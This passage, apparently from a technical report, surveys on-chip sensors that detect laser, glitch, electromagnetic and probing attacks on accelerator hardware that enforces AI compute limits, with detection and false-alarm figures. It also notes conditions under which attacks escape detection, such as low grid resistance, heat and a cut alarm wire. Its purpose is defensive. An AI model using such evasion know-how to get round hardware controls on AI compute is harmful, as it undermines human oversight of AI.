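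A low-resistance grid makes the trace fainter. The same 1 milliamp that causes a 50-millivolt drop through 50 ohms causes only a 1-millivolt drop through 1 ohm. In the simulations for *DELFINES*, most of the faults that escaped the sensor occurred at 1 ohm, the lowest resistance tested. Ebrahimabadi and colleagues consider that value unrealistic and cite an estimate of at least about 10 ohms for a circuit of typical size. At 10 ohms, the drop would be only 10 millivolts. Chip designers try to keep the resistance low to limit ordinary supply drops. Capacitance in the grid, which stores charge and smooths out brief dips, had little effect on detection in these simulations.

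Heat and a low supply voltage also weaken the trace. In either case, the switched-on transistor supplies less current to hold the output steady, so the attacker needs a smaller gate current, and the current through the well shrinks with it. This is a problem for a compute limit because the accelerator's owner controls both the cooling and the power supply.

A chip's layout can make the trace stronger. Ebrahimabadi and colleagues suggest surrounding important gates with dummy cells, which add well area without adding drains that an attacker could use. This raises $N$ but takes up space on the chip, so it might suit a single guarantee processor better than thousands of security blocks that would each need the extra space.

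### What changes as transistors shrink

Light can't be focused to a spot much smaller than its wavelength, which limits a near-infrared laser to about 1 micrometre. Transistors have kept shrinking, and Dutertre (2018) notes in *Hardware attacks* that a spot of this size covered a single transistor on the secure chips of 2002 but a whole logic gate on those of 2018. Viera and colleagues compare rows of cells 12.5 micrometres high at 250 nanometres with rows 1.2 micrometres high at 28 nanometres. A 5-micrometre spot fits inside one of the older cells but covers about four rows of the newer ones.

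This makes it harder to disturb one gate without affecting its neighbours, but laser attacks are still possible. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment that produced single-bit faults on both 90- and 45-nanometre chips, though with some limitations on the smaller one. *Large Laser Spots and Fault Sensitivity Analysis* (2016) questions whether an attacker needs a small spot at all. In its experiment, an artificially large spot was enough to attack a microcontroller's encryption circuit, and the paper concludes that the newest transistors offer "no intrinsic protection". An attack on a licence check may not require much precision either, since errors in nearby gates may not matter as long as the chip keeps working.

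The stronger trace may therefore help the defender more than the loss of precision does. $N$ for a single cell seems to change little between generations. Ebrahimabadi and colleagues calculated 9.5 for an inverter at 32 nanometres, which is within the range they give for 28 nanometres. But a laser spot that covers many cells draws current through all of their wells, and these currents add up, so an attacker who needs to hit only one gate causes a supply drop from the whole group.

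A different kind of silicon could also make a laser attack harder to carry out and easier to detect. Dutertre and colleagues built almost identical 28-nanometre encryption chips in ordinary silicon and in a version with a thin insulating layer under each transistor. With a 30-picosecond pulse and a 5-micrometre spot, faults began at 0.3 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) on the ordinary chip and 2.1 nanojoules on the insulated one. The insulation removes the junction under the drain but leaves the one around the well, so the extra light an attacker needs should also make the supply drop larger. The larger drop is an inference from the chip's structure, since the experiment measured when faults began, not the supply drop.

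### Tests on 16-nanometre chips

Most of the evidence above comes from transistors of 28 nanometres or larger, but AI accelerators such as the H100 use much smaller ones. Some measurements exist at 16 nanometres, mainly from engineers who use lasers to imitate the effects of radiation in space. By that size, manufacturers had switched to FinFETs, transistors in which current flows through a thin upright fin.

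*SEE Sensitivity Evaluation for Commercial 16 nm SRAM-FPGA* (2019) tested an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Laser pulses lasting 25 picoseconds entered through the back of the chip in a 5-micrometre spot. Stored bits began to flip at 3.5 nanojoules, and errors in two to four bits at a time began at 7.8 nanojoules. At 11.6 nanojoules the chip went into latch-up, in which an unintended path inside the silicon conducts a large current until someone cuts the power. Above that energy, latch-up could destroy the chip within three to five seconds.

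During these tests, software monitored the chip's voltages and currents through the circuit board, and they stayed basically stable below 11.6 nanojoules. Between 3.5 and 11.6 nanojoules, the laser therefore changed stored data with no obvious sign outside the chip. The supply voltage inside may still have dropped, since such a short, local disturbance could easily disappear before it reached the board. A monitor on the board would be a poor defence against this attack, so the sensor would have to be on the chip.

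Latch-up is much easier to notice. In *Analysis of the Single-Event Latch-Up Cross section*, Fongral, Pouget and colleagues (2024) identified the sensitive areas of another 16-nanometre chip from the rise in current, emitted light and changes in the chip's behaviour. But a careful attacker would try to avoid latch-up because it can make the chip unresponsive or destroy it.

The difference between the 3.5 nanojoules here and the 0.3 on Dutertre and colleagues' ordinary 28-nanometre chip doesn't show that smaller transistors resist lasers better, because the chips had different circuits and the laboratories used different equipment.

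### Power wires on the back of the chip

Backside power delivery, used in the newest manufacturing processes, may change both the attack and its trace. In most chips, power and signals share the metal layers on the front, but this design moves the power wires to the back. Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) reports that this significantly reduces supply drops, and that the dense metal blocks the infrared light engineers normally shine through the back to find defects. The metal would also obstruct an attacker's laser aimed through the back.

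Tech Design Forums' *Backside metal defends against IR drop and side-channel attacks* covers work at Japanese universities that also found benefits for both the power supply and security. However, the power supply benefit could make a laser harder to detect. If an attacker did get light to the transistors, perhaps by removing some of the metal, the lower resistance would make the supply drop smaller, and a sensor designed for an older chip might miss it. This follows from the formula for the supply drop, not from a test, so a manufacturer would need to measure the drop on the actual chip.

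### Traces of other attacks

A voltage glitch reaches the whole chip, so a sensor almost anywhere on the power grid could detect it. A clock glitch can leave the supply voltage unchanged, so a voltage sensor could miss it. But it produces a clock cycle of the wrong length, which a circuit that compares a signal's delay with the clock could detect. *Physical Attack Protection Techniques for IC Chip Level Hardware Security* (Nagata, Miki and Miura, 2022) puts the area affected by an electromagnetic attack at 100 micrometres or more across, compared with about 1 micrometre for light. The effects of electromagnetic pulses are also harder to predict. In *Harmonic Response of Ring Oscillators* (El Amraoui, Douadi and colleagues, 2024), the response of ring oscillators on an FPGA varied with the oscillator's position and with the timing, width and strength of the pulse. The usual model of a brief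 error in a single gate explained only part of the response, even after one pulse.

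## How do on-chip sensors detect an attack?

A physical attack can create stray current in the silicon, slow the gates, produce a clock cycle of the wrong length or cause a calculation error. Engineers have built sensors for each of these effects. No single sensor detects every attack, and an attacker who only wants to read a chip's secrets may cause no error, so a well-protected chip would need several kinds of sensor.

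Most of the test chips protect AES, a widely used encryption standard. An attacker who causes errors in an AES circuit can compare its faulty outputs with correct ones and work out the secret key. Someone attacking a licence check instead wants the chip to accept an invalid licence. The same sensors can detect the disturbance in both cases, but the best response may differ.

### Light, stray current and magnetic fields

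The most direct way to detect a laser is to measure its light. *Silicon Proven 1.29 μm × 1.8 μm 65nm Sub-Vt Optical Sensor* presents a light sensor of only about 2.3 square micrometres. But a focused laser lights up such a small area that a chip would need a dense array of these sensors to be sure of detecting it.

The current that the light creates spreads further. *A 286 F2/Cell Distributed Bulk-Current Sensor and Secure Flush Code Eraser* (Matsuda, Fujii and colleagues, 2018) describes a chip built to measure this current. The silicon around each transistor, called the bulk, connects to the supply or to ground, and almost no current normally flows through that connection. The sensor adds a transistor to the connection, which is always on and acts as a small resistor. When a laser pulse sends current through it, the voltage across it rises and turns on a second transistor, which flips a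 stored bit and raises the alarm.

Matsuda and colleagues spread 336 of these sensors across an AES circuit made in an old 180-nanometre process. The sensors were 60 micrometres apart in one direction but only 6 in the other, because each strip of n-type well needed its own sensors. The team estimated that a current pulse of about 500 microamps would flip a stored bit and designed the sensors to react at 200 microamps. In laser tests on the finished chip, bits began to flip at 4.2 nanojoules, and the sensors reacted to far less energy. The tests covered only 258 of the sensors, because the opening in the circuit board exposed only part of the chip.

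When an alarm goes off, switches disconnect the AES circuit from its supply and ground while another switch drains the remaining charge, so the faulty output disappears before an attacker can collect it. The voltage fell from 1.8 to about 0.6 volts in 2 nanoseconds. The sensors alone added 19.6% to the circuit's area, and the complete protection added 28%. The circuit's top speed fell by 6.8% because its power passes through the switches.

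Two nanoseconds is a small part of a clock cycle at 24 megahertz, the speed for which Matsuda and colleagues give the chip's power use. At one gigahertz it is two full cycles, enough time for a wrong "licence valid" bit to reach other circuits. An accelerator could avoid this by waiting a few cycles before acting on the result of a licence check, which would barely slow it down because the checks are rare.

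Cutting the power would work well with Petrie's security blocks. Each block starts with an allowance of zero, so an interruption would erase the rest of the owner's current licence and unlock nothing. The designers would only have to ensure that the logic a block controls stops when the block has no power.

False alarms are a more awkward problem. Matsuda and colleagues trace the bulk-current sensor to a 2006 design for detecting errors caused by radiation. A cosmic ray creates the same kind of current as a laser pulse, so the sensor has no obvious way to distinguish them. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, natural radiation would probably set off some alarms.

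Later designs take up less space. He, Su and Yang (2025), in *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation*, cite an area overhead of 20% for one set of light sensors and 3% for a laser detector that Intel built from ordinary inverters. They argue that such sensors are enough to stop most laser attacks, because the attacker needs expensive equipment and the defender needs only a little silicon. That argument is weaker for a compute limit, since an owner with thousands of accelerators to unlock could easily justify buying the equipment. In April 2026, Berkowitz, Atias and colleagues presented an adjustable laser sensor in *A Reference-Less Inverter-Amplifier Based Programmable Laser Attack Sensor with 30mV Sensitivity*.

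A coil can detect electromagnetic pulses, much as a light sensor detects lasers, because a changing magnetic field creates a voltage in it. Uhle, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Coil-Based Detection and Concurrent Error Correction Against EMFI*, built a 65-nanometre chip with coils of several sizes in several positions. When they attacked it with a commercial pulse probe, the coils were an effective and inexpensive way to detect the attempts.

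### Ring oscillators

Because voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers can all slow the gates, a sensor that measures gate delay can respond to several kinds of attack. The simplest is a ring oscillator, the loop of inverters that Petrie's blocks use to generate random numbers. Yao, Kiaei and colleagues (2021), in *Programmable Ring Oscillator (PRO)*, give its frequency as

$$f = \frac{1}{2nt}$$

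where $n$ is the number of inverters and $t$ is the delay of each. With 21 inverters and a delay of 0.05 nanoseconds, the loop oscillates at 476 megahertz. A counter would record 476 oscillations in a microsecond, or 433 if a supply drop slowed the inverters by 10% for the whole time. But if the drop lasted only one nanosecond, the total would change by less than a twentieth of one oscillation, and the counter would miss it. Ring oscillators with counters are therefore better at detecting long disturbances than short ones.

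Yao and colleagues put 36 oscillators on an FPGA, using 4.1% of its logic. To imitate a voltage attack, they switched on high-power circuits elsewhere on the chip until an AES circuit produced errors. The oscillators nearest the high-power circuits slowed the most, which let the researchers locate those circuits to an approximate row and the correct half of the chip. An accelerator could use this information to shut down only the affected part.

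Electromagnetic pulses changed the frequency of some oscillators and corrupted the counters of others, which gave an impossible reading of about 40 million megahertz. Such a reading is easy to recognise as a sign of trouble, but it also means that an attack can disrupt the sensor itself. Yao and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the sensors, which designers of a compute limit could not safely assume.

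A ring oscillator can respond faster if a circuit compares the timing of its individual oscillations. *An Electromagnetic Fault Injection Sensor using Hogge Phase-Detector* (He, Breier and Bhasin) reports that a sensor using this approach on an FPGA detected 93.15% of electromagnetic faults.

### The time-to-digital converter

A time-to-digital converter measures gate delay in every clock cycle. It is a chain of inverters, each with a flip-flop attached. A signal enters the chain at the start of a cycle, and at the next clock edge the flip-flops record how far it has travelled. Neighbouring flip-flops normally store opposite bits because an inverter separates them. At the point the signal has reached, two neighbours store the same bit, and the position of that pair is the sensor's reading.

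Suppose that each inverter takes 0.05 nanoseconds and a clock cycle lasts 1 nanosecond. The signal passes 20 inverters in a normal cycle, and different disturbances change the reading as follows:

| Disturbance | Delay per inverter | Length of cycle | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 ns | 1.0 ns | 20 |
| Supply drop slows the gates by 10% | 0.055 ns | 1.0 ns | 18 |
| Supply drop slows the gates by 28% | 0.064 ns | 1.0 ns | 15 |
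| Clock glitch shortens the cycle | 0.050 ns | 0.8 ns | 16 |
| Supply drop slows the gates by 10%, but for only 0.25 ns | 0.055 ns for a quarter of the cycle | 1.0 ns | 19 |

The first two supply drops match the earlier examples of a 50-millivolt drop from a 1-volt supply and a 100-millivolt drop from 0.9 volts. A laser is harder to detect than a voltage glitch because a short pulse slows the signal for only part of its path. As the last row shows, the reading then changes by one step, which normal activity could also cause.

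Temperature changes the reading too. In *HEED*, Nabhan, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues (2026) built three converters with 128 inverters each on an FPGA running at 50 megahertz. One gave readings of about 104 at 20 °C and 95 at 125 °C. A fixed alarm threshold would have to allow for that whole range and might miss an attack that moved the reading by less. Temperature barely changes in one cycle, but an attack can move the reading suddenly, so HEED compares readings from successive cycles and raises an alarm when they differ by more than 2.

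Nabhan and colleagues attacked an AES circuit on the same FPGA with electromagnetic pulses, and a single sensor detected all 144 faults they caused. It also raised alarms for thousands of weaker pulses that caused no fault, which would give a chip time to respond before an attacker found settings that did. The sensor could still miss some faults, since one that missed 2% of them would have about a 5% chance of detecting all 144. Detection took about three clock cycles, so here too a chip would have to wait briefly before acting on a licence check.

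The sensor raised 17 false alarms in 1,650 tests with deliberate electrical noise and temperature changes. Nabhan and colleagues describe this as a rate of about 1%, but that is per test. If every test recorded the usual 21 clock cycles, all 1,650 together covered less than a thousandth of a second. The noise may have been harsher than in normal operation, so the result doesn't predict how often an accelerator would raise a false alarm. It does show that a 1% rate in such tests can be far too high for continuous use.

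Comparing successive readings also fails to detect a gradual change, so the chip would need fixed limits on voltage, temperature and clock speed as well.

HEED's tests used electromagnetic pulses, while the *DELFINES* study simulated a similar sensor under laser attack. Intel's tunable replica circuit also measures delay, using a line that engineers adjust to match the slowest path in the circuit it protects.

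### Checking the clock

The monitor that He, Su and Yang built at Rice University checks the length of each clock pulse. When the chip starts, the monitor adjusts a delay line until a signal takes as long to pass through it as the clock stays high, which is normally 2 nanoseconds at 250 megahertz. In every later cycle, the monitor checks whether the clock goes low within an acceptable window around that time, for example between 1.8 and 2.2 nanoseconds. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an alarm in the same cycle.

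He et al. divide clock glitches into twelve types, in which the attacker adds a pulse, removes one, changes its length or shifts its timing. A monitor that checks only the high part of the clock cycle can detect nine types, and a second that checks the low part detects the other three. They built the monitors in a 65-nanometre process and tested a pair with 100 glitches of each type at each setting. The pair detected every glitch with windows of up to 400 picoseconds, but with windows of 500 picoseconds or more it could not distinguish eight of the types from the clock's ordinary variation.

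The monitor also detects voltage glitches. A lower voltage slows the delay line but not the clock, so the clock pulse appears too short. In tests, the monitor detected a 120-millivolt drop that lasted 9 nanoseconds, as well as weaker but continuous electromagnetic interference and sudden heating or cooling. It raised no alarm when the temperature rose slowly from −40 to 125 °C, because it keeps readjusting its delay line. This avoids false alarms, but it means the monitor, like HEED's method, can miss gradual changes.

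A laser pulse can flip a stored bit without changing the clock or delaying any signal, and He and colleagues leave detecting such attacks to other sensors. Even when a laser lowers the supply voltage, the drop may be less than half as deep as the voltage glitch in their test and last only a few hundred picoseconds.

Tests on 50 chips mainly measured the range of clock speeds to which the monitor could adjust. That range varied little from chip to chip, so a manufacturer may not have to calibrate each monitor by hand. The tests don't show that all 50 chips would detect attacks equally well.

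Each monitor occupies 1,500 square micrometres and uses about half a milliwatt at 250 megahertz. In a 28-nanometre layout that He and colleagues produced but did not manufacture, the monitor occupies 459 square micrometres. At that size, one monitor for each of 10,000 security blocks would take up about 4.6 square millimetres of an accelerator that measures several hundred.

A monitor designed for the clock may miss a voltage glitch that causes an error without disturbing the clock. Ray, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A 54µW Design-Agnostic Clock, Voltage, and EM-Pulse Fault-Injection Attack Detection*, therefore built separate clock and voltage detectors on a 65-nanometre chip. The clock detector measures the length of each pulse using a voltage that rises while the clock is high. The voltage detector responds to how quickly the supply voltage changes. It raised an alarm within 0.9 nanoseconds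 of the start of a glitch and also detected electromagnetic pulses. The clock detector takes up 2,250 square micrometres, and the voltage detector takes up 1,500.

The clock detector caught every added or removed pulse in the tests, but its success with the other eight types of glitch depended on the size of the glitch. For one pair of types, it missed all 100 glitches at widths of 1.2 nanoseconds or less and caught all of them at 2.4 nanoseconds or more. Ray and colleagues report that the detector was reliable at the widths most likely to cause an error in their encryption circuit. A different circuit could be vulnerable at other widths, so a manufacturer would have to repeat the tests on the licence-checking circuit.

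### Checking for wrong results

A chip can also check its calculations for errors, whatever caused them. The check that needs the least circuitry uses a parity bit, an extra bit that records whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The group 1011 contains three 1s, so its parity is odd. If an attack flips one of those bits, the parity becomes even and no longer matches the record, but if it flips two, the parity is odd again and the check misses the error.

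Intel used this method in an AES engine made with its advanced Intel 4 manufacturing process. *A 100-Gbps Fault-Injection Attack-Resistant AES-256 Engine* (2023) describes using parity to check the simpler encryption steps. For the step that replaces a number with its inverse, the engine checks that the two multiply to 1. The engineers also mixed the storage for different bytes together, so that one laser spot is less likely to flip two bits of the same byte, which parity would miss.

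Without protection, the engine gave up its key after 6.6 million encryptions under laser attack. These produced eight useful faulty outputs, enough to narrow the key to a single possibility. The checks caught 99.1% of laser-induced errors, and Intel reports that an attacker would then need 111 times as many encryptions. The second number follows from the first:

$$\frac{1}{1-0.991} \approx 111$$

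If 0.9% of errors escape the checks, the attacker has to cause 111 times as many to get the same number of useful ones. That would take about 730 million encryptions, which an engine running at 100 gigabits per second could complete in about a second. In practice the attack would take much longer, because the attacker has to aim and fire the laser. The checks slow an attack but don't prevent it unless the chip also stops repeated attempts. An attacker who needs only one wrong answer from a licence check would have an easier task than one who needs eight faulty outputs.

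Intel added a laser detector to the engine as a second defence. It also gave the checking circuits extra time to finish, so that when the supply voltage falls, the encryption fails before the checks do. This left a margin of 40 millivolts and helped make a low-voltage attack require 10,000 times as many encryptions. The protection did not slow the engine, but it took up space. Ray and colleagues say that an AES error checker, apparently Intel's, added 40% to the area.

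Error checks have to fit the calculation they protect. He et al. point out that Intel's checks would need a complete redesign for any other circuit, and that checking a general-purpose processor is especially hard because it can run any program. A security block only has to verify signatures, so its designers could build in error checks suited to that task. A FlexHEG's guarantee processor would be harder to protect this way.

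Another option is to do every calculation twice and compare the results. Matsuda and colleagues estimate that this adds more than 200% to power use and area, and cite work in which several well-timed laser pulses defeated it. Extra circuitry can even make a chip more vulnerable. Uhle and colleagues built a chip with error-correcting logic as well as coils, and the logic made the chip more susceptible to electromagnetic faults.

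### Detecting optical probing

Optical probing reads data from a chip without causing an error, so error checks don't detect it. The attacker shines infrared light through the back of the chip and measures the reflection, which depends on whether each transistor is on or off. The light's wavelength is too long to free charge in the silicon, so a bulk-current sensor may not detect the attack either.

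This attack matters only if the chip contains a secret, such as the shared keys in some of Petrie's variant blocks or the private keys in a FlexHEG.

In one form of probing, the attacker stops the clock and varies the supply voltage at a steady rate to take an image of the chip's stored data. Farheen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Twofold Clock and Voltage-based Detection Method for Laser Logic State Imaging*, designed a sensor for each of these steps. The clock sensor uses its own oscillator to check whether the main clock is still running, and raises an alarm after five checks without a change. At the simulated oscillator speed of about 43 megahertz, five checks take roughly a tenth of a microsecond. In an earlier attack that the researchers cite, reading 16 bits took 2.7 minutes.

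A clock sensor built on a small FPGA detected a stopped clock and used about 10% of the FPGA's main logic resources. A voltage sensor, tested only in simulation, became less accurate at high temperatures. Accelerators often stop parts of their clock to save power, so a real chip would have to signal to the clock sensor when a pause is legitimate.

A probing laser also heats the silicon. *Laser Voltage Probing Attack Detection via Leakage Shift Monitoring Without Dedicated Sensors* (Alioto, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the protected circuit itself to detect this heat. The chip briefly disconnects the circuit from its power supply and measures how fast the voltage falls. Warm transistors leak much more current, so the voltage falls faster if a laser is shining on them. On a 28-nanometre test chip, this method added 4.35% to the area and clearly distinguished probing from normal operation.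 The circuit has to pause for each measurement, which would be easier for a licence-checking circuit than for an accelerator's arithmetic units.

An attacker might instead tap the connections between chips. *2/Lane Variation-Tolerant Probing-Attack Detector* (Li, Wan and colleagues, February 2026) presents a detector for probes on such a link. The detector is relevant to designs in which a guarantee processor and an accelerator are separate chips that exchange data.

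### Checking the rest of the package

Manufacturers increasingly build a processor from several smaller chips, called chiplets, on a shared base called an interposer. An owner might try to replace a chiplet or alter the wiring between chiplets. *ChipletQuake* (Monfared, Safa and Tajik, 2025) presents a way for one chiplet to check its neighbours through their shared power grid, without exchanging any data with them.

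The checking chiplet switches groups of inverters on and off at a series of frequencies, and its time-to-digital converters measure how the supply voltage responds. The response depends on the electrical properties of everything connected to the power grid, so any change to a neighbouring chiplet or the interposer can alter it, even the addition of an inactive circuit. The system compares the response with measurements taken when the package was known to be genuine. It can choose a different combination of frequencies, inverters and sensors each time, which makes it harder for an attacker to replay an old response.

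Monfared and colleagues tested the method on an FPGA with three logic chiplets. It could distinguish a design with 129 connections between two chiplets from one with 133, detect a change in wiring two chiplets away, and find a small malicious circuit hidden in an AES design. The researchers made all these changes by reprogramming the FPGA. Physical alterations such as cutting a wire or replacing a chiplet may produce different signals, so the method still needs to be tested against them.

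ChipletQuake is too slow to catch a glitch, since each test used 500 to 1,000 sets of measurements. It would be more useful for regular inspections. A regulator could have an accelerator check its own package before issuing a new licence, which might reveal that the owner had removed or bypassed a guarantee processor. The regulator would need reliable reference measurements and a way to know that the result came from the real chip.

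### Which attacks the sensors cover

The table gives the strongest test of each approach. "Chip" means a custom-made chip, and a dash means none of the studies above tested that combination.

| Attack | Light, current or field | Gate delay | Clock or voltage monitor | Error checks | Probing sensor | ChipletQuake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | – | FPGA | Chip | Chip (low voltage) | – | – |
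| Clock glitch | – | FPGA (caused by electromagnetic pulses) | Chip | – | – | – |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Chip (coils) | FPGA | Chip | Chip (extra logic increased faults) | – | – |
| Laser fault injection | Chip | Simulation | Does not cover direct bit flips | Chip (99.1% of errors) | – | – |
| Optical probing | – | – | – | Cannot detect it | Chip | – |
| Altered chip or package | – | – | – | – | – | FPGA (imitated by reprogramming) |

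All of these results depend on the sensor and its alarm wire still working. Farheen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could cut the wire with a focused ion beam, but they expect finding it to be slow and expensive. An owner of many identical accelerators would have to locate the wire only once, but would still have to cut it on every chip.

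## Can a sensor tell an attack from normal switching noise?

A time-to-digital converter measures how slow a chip's gates are. Voltage, temperature and ageing all change its reading, so a change doesn't by itself identify the cause or prove an attack (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, *NonSense*, 2026). Chip designers use a similar circuit to catch harmless supply drops. The detector in *Experimental Verification of Fast Voltage Droop Correction Circuits* (2026) sends signals down two delay lines, one on the normal supply and one on the supply under test, and raises a flag if the line under test lags too far behind, which either a laser pulse or a burst of arithmetic could cause.

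A sensor may be able to tell a voltage glitch from normal switching noise by how far the voltage drops. A glitch causes an error only if it slows the gates by more than the slack designers leave for ordinary conditions. Leng, Zu and Reddi, in *GPU Voltage Noise*, measured slack of up to 23% of the normal supply voltage on four commercial graphics cards. Leng, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues, in *Safe Limits on Voltage Reduction Efficiency in GPUs*, found about 20% across two generations of GPU. A sensor that triggered just before the slack ran out would ignore most ordinary dips and still catch a glitch deep enough to cause an error. A laser is harder to catch because it can flip a bit while the supply voltage stays within the slack.

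### The DELFINES simulations

Ebrahimabadi and colleagues studied the laser problem in *DELFINES* by simulating a delay sensor next to one small component of a cipher, built from 45-nanometre transistors. The sensor had ten inverters followed by another 115 that each fed a flip-flop, which made it about a third the size of the complete cipher.

They varied four conditions: the supply voltage (16 values from 0.65 to 1.4 volts), the temperature (33 values from −10 to 150 °C), the resistance of the power grid (11 values from 1 to 100 ohms) and its capacitance (10 values). This gave

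$$16 \times 33 \times 11 \times 10 = 58{,}080$$

combinations. For each one, they estimated the smallest gate current that would flip the component's output, and assumed that the pulse drew ten times as much current through the power grid. The weakest pulse that works leaves the faintest trace, so this was a hard test for the sensor.

The sensor raises an alarm when

$$|r_i - \bar{r}_{i-1}| \geq 2$$

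where $r_i$ is the reading in the current clock cycle and $\bar{r}_{i-1}$ is the average over the eight cycles before it. In one example, at 1 volt, 80 °C and 50 ohms, the reading was 48 before the pulse and 44 during it. The difference from the average was 4, so the alarm went off.

If the reading stayed at 44, the average would fall by half a step per cycle as new readings replaced the old ones. After four cycles the average would be 46 and the alarm would still be on. One cycle later the difference would be only 1.5 and the alarm would stop. The average also follows gradual changes, so slow warming caused no false alarms in the researchers' analysis.

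### Where the sensor misses attacks

The sensor detected about 91% of the faults at −10 °C and 81% at 80 °C. Most of the misses occurred at 1 ohm, one of 11 resistance values. Missing every fault at 1 ohm and no others would give a detection rate of 90.9%, almost exactly the result at −10 °C.

With resistances of 10 to 100 ohms, the sensor detected over 95% of faults in both the commercial temperature range (0 to 70 °C) and the industrial one (−10 to 85 °C). But these averages include cold chips, on which the sensor works best. At 80 °C, it detected 81% of faults across all resistances. Even if it missed every fault at 1 ohm, it must also have missed about 11% of those at higher resistances.

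A busy accelerator runs hot and at a low supply voltage, about 0.6 to 0.8 volts according to *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026). The simulated sensor also missed more faults at low voltages, and only a quarter of the combinations were at 0.8 volts or below, so the published averages may be too optimistic for an accelerator. The effect could be smaller than it looks, though, because manufacturers design modern transistors for these voltages, while 45-nanometre transistors would be unusually slow at them.

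A detection rate of 91% means that the sensor caught the pulse in 91% of the simulated operating conditions, not that a particular chip would catch 91 of every 100 pulses. The simulations included no random noise, so under any one set of conditions the sensor would either always catch a given pulse or always miss it. An attacker would therefore gain nothing by repeating the same pulse under the same conditions.

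A smaller set of 81 simulations with 32-nanometre transistors gave a similar result, with the sensor missing faults only at 1 ohm. None of those simulations used a supply below 1.05 volts. Ebrahimabadi and colleagues did not test the sensor on a real chip, but they expect the simulations to agree well with one because an earlier experiment with ring oscillators matched the same model of the power grid.

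Their 2022 pilot study covered only one voltage and temperature, 1 volt and 85 °C. It detected 87% of the faults from pulses lasting 1.5 clock cycles and 78% from pulses lasting 16. The pilot's alarm went off after a change of one step, and the one in *DELFINES* after two, but these thresholds can't be compared by step count alone because the pilot's steps were much coarser. At about 0.95 volts, the supply had to fall by 45 millivolts to move the pilot's reading by one step. The later sensor's reading at 80 °C was 48 at 1 volt and 51 at 1.05 volts, or about 17 millivolts per step, so a drop of about 33 millivolts would set off its alarm.

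### False alarms in the simulations

To test for false alarms, Ebrahimabadi and colleagues changed the supply voltage by 1% in a single clock cycle with no laser present. The sensor raised an alarm in 3.03% of cases, and in 1.32% of cases when the change was 0.8%.

These are the chances of a false alarm per step, not per clock cycle, so a designer would need to know how often such steps occur to calculate the rate of false alarms. If each of 1,000 sensors were exposed to one 1% step a second, the chip would raise about 30 false alarms a second.

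The same voltage step can set off the alarm under some conditions but not others. With a 1.15-volt supply, the voltage had to fall by 36 millivolts at −10 °C, 49 millivolts at 70 °C and 94 millivolts at 150 °C to move the reading by two increments, which triggers the alarm. A 1% step is only 11.5 millivolts, so it triggers the alarm only where the sensor is unusually sensitive. A 5% step is about 58 millivolts, enough to trigger it at 70 °C but not at 150 °C.

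Ebrahimabadi and colleagues accept that a real chip's supply voltage can vary by 5%, but argue that it can't do so within one clock cycle, because the power supply has a large capacitance and reacts slowly. They consider even their 1% test too pessimistic. Their low false-alarm figures therefore depend on how fast the supply voltage changes in practice.

### Choosing a threshold

To put numbers on the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, suppose that switching noise makes the reading differ from its recent average by a random amount that follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of half a step. On the *DELFINES* sensor, that would be about 8 millivolts. If a laser pulse lowers the reading by four steps, as in the earlier example, and the clock runs at 1.5 gigahertz, a single sensor would perform as follows:

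| Threshold | Chance of a false alarm per reading | False alarms | Chance of missing the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 4.6% | 68 million a second | 1 in a billion |
| 2 steps | 0.0063% | 95,000 a second | 0.0032% |
| 3 steps | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 3 a second | 2.3% |
| 4 steps | 1.2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 1 every 6 days | 50% |

At four steps, the sensor would miss half the attacks, and a chip with 1,000 of these sensors would still raise a false alarm about every nine minutes.

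The number of readings is what makes this so difficult. One thousand sensors running at 1.5 gigahertz take

$$1{,}000 \times 1.5\times10^{9} \times 3.16\times10^{7} \approx 4.7\times10^{19}$$

readings in a year, where the last factor is the number of seconds. To average one false alarm a year, the chance per reading would have to be about 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup>. For one false alarm a year across a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, it would have to be about 2 × 10<sup>−25</sup>.

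If the noise followed a bell curve, a chance of 2 × 10<sup>−20</sup> would require a threshold about 9.3 standard deviations from the average. With a two-step threshold, the standard deviation could be no more than 3.6 millivolts, which is less than half a percent of a 0.8-volt supply. Real switching noise does not follow a bell curve exactly. Programs can produce large drops far more often than the curve predicts, so a manufacturer would have to measure the rate by running many chips for a long time on realistic work.

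Some designers calculate the threshold. *Quantitative digital sensor*, a patent text, describes minimising a quantity that depends on the probabilities of both false alarms and missed attacks. For a compute limit, the designer would also have to decide how much harm each kind of error does. The threshold with the fewest total errors could be a poor choice if a false alarm loses a second of computing and a missed attack unlocks a chip for a week.

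*Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, a guide for researchers submitting to a leading chip-design conference, warns that an attacker may deliberately trigger false alarms to make a device unavailable. An accelerator's owner would gain little by interrupting their own work, but a customer renting part of a data centre could try to disrupt other customers. An owner might also cite frequent false alarms to argue for a less sensitive threshold.

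The right threshold may change as the chip ages. Cetin and colleagues kept an FPGA at 85 °C with its supply voltage 20% above normal to speed up ageing. After 535 hours, the reading of a time-to-digital converter had fallen from 58.0 to 32.4, and 78% of that drop came in the first 100 hours. A ring oscillator on the same chip slowed by only about 2.6%, so slower gates alone may not explain the drop.

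Comparing each reading with a recent average cancels out the shift, but the sensor may still become less sensitive. If its response to a supply drop shrank in proportion to its reading, a pulse that once moved the reading by four steps would move it by only 2.2, barely enough to set off an alarm with a two-step threshold.

### How noisy is an AI accelerator?

An accelerator draws a huge current at a low voltage. At 700 watts and 0.8 volts, the current is 875 amps. Zahner and colleagues expect processors to reach 2,000 amps or more by 2028. They give 5 to 10% as the usual limit on how far the voltage may stray from its target. Keeping the drop to 5%, or 40 millivolts, when the current rises from zero to its maximum requires

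$$Z = \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta I} = \frac{0.04\ \text{V}}{875\ \text{A}} \approx 46\ \text{microohms}$$

Here $Z$ is impedance, which includes resistance as well as the effects of the wires' inductance and the capacitors.

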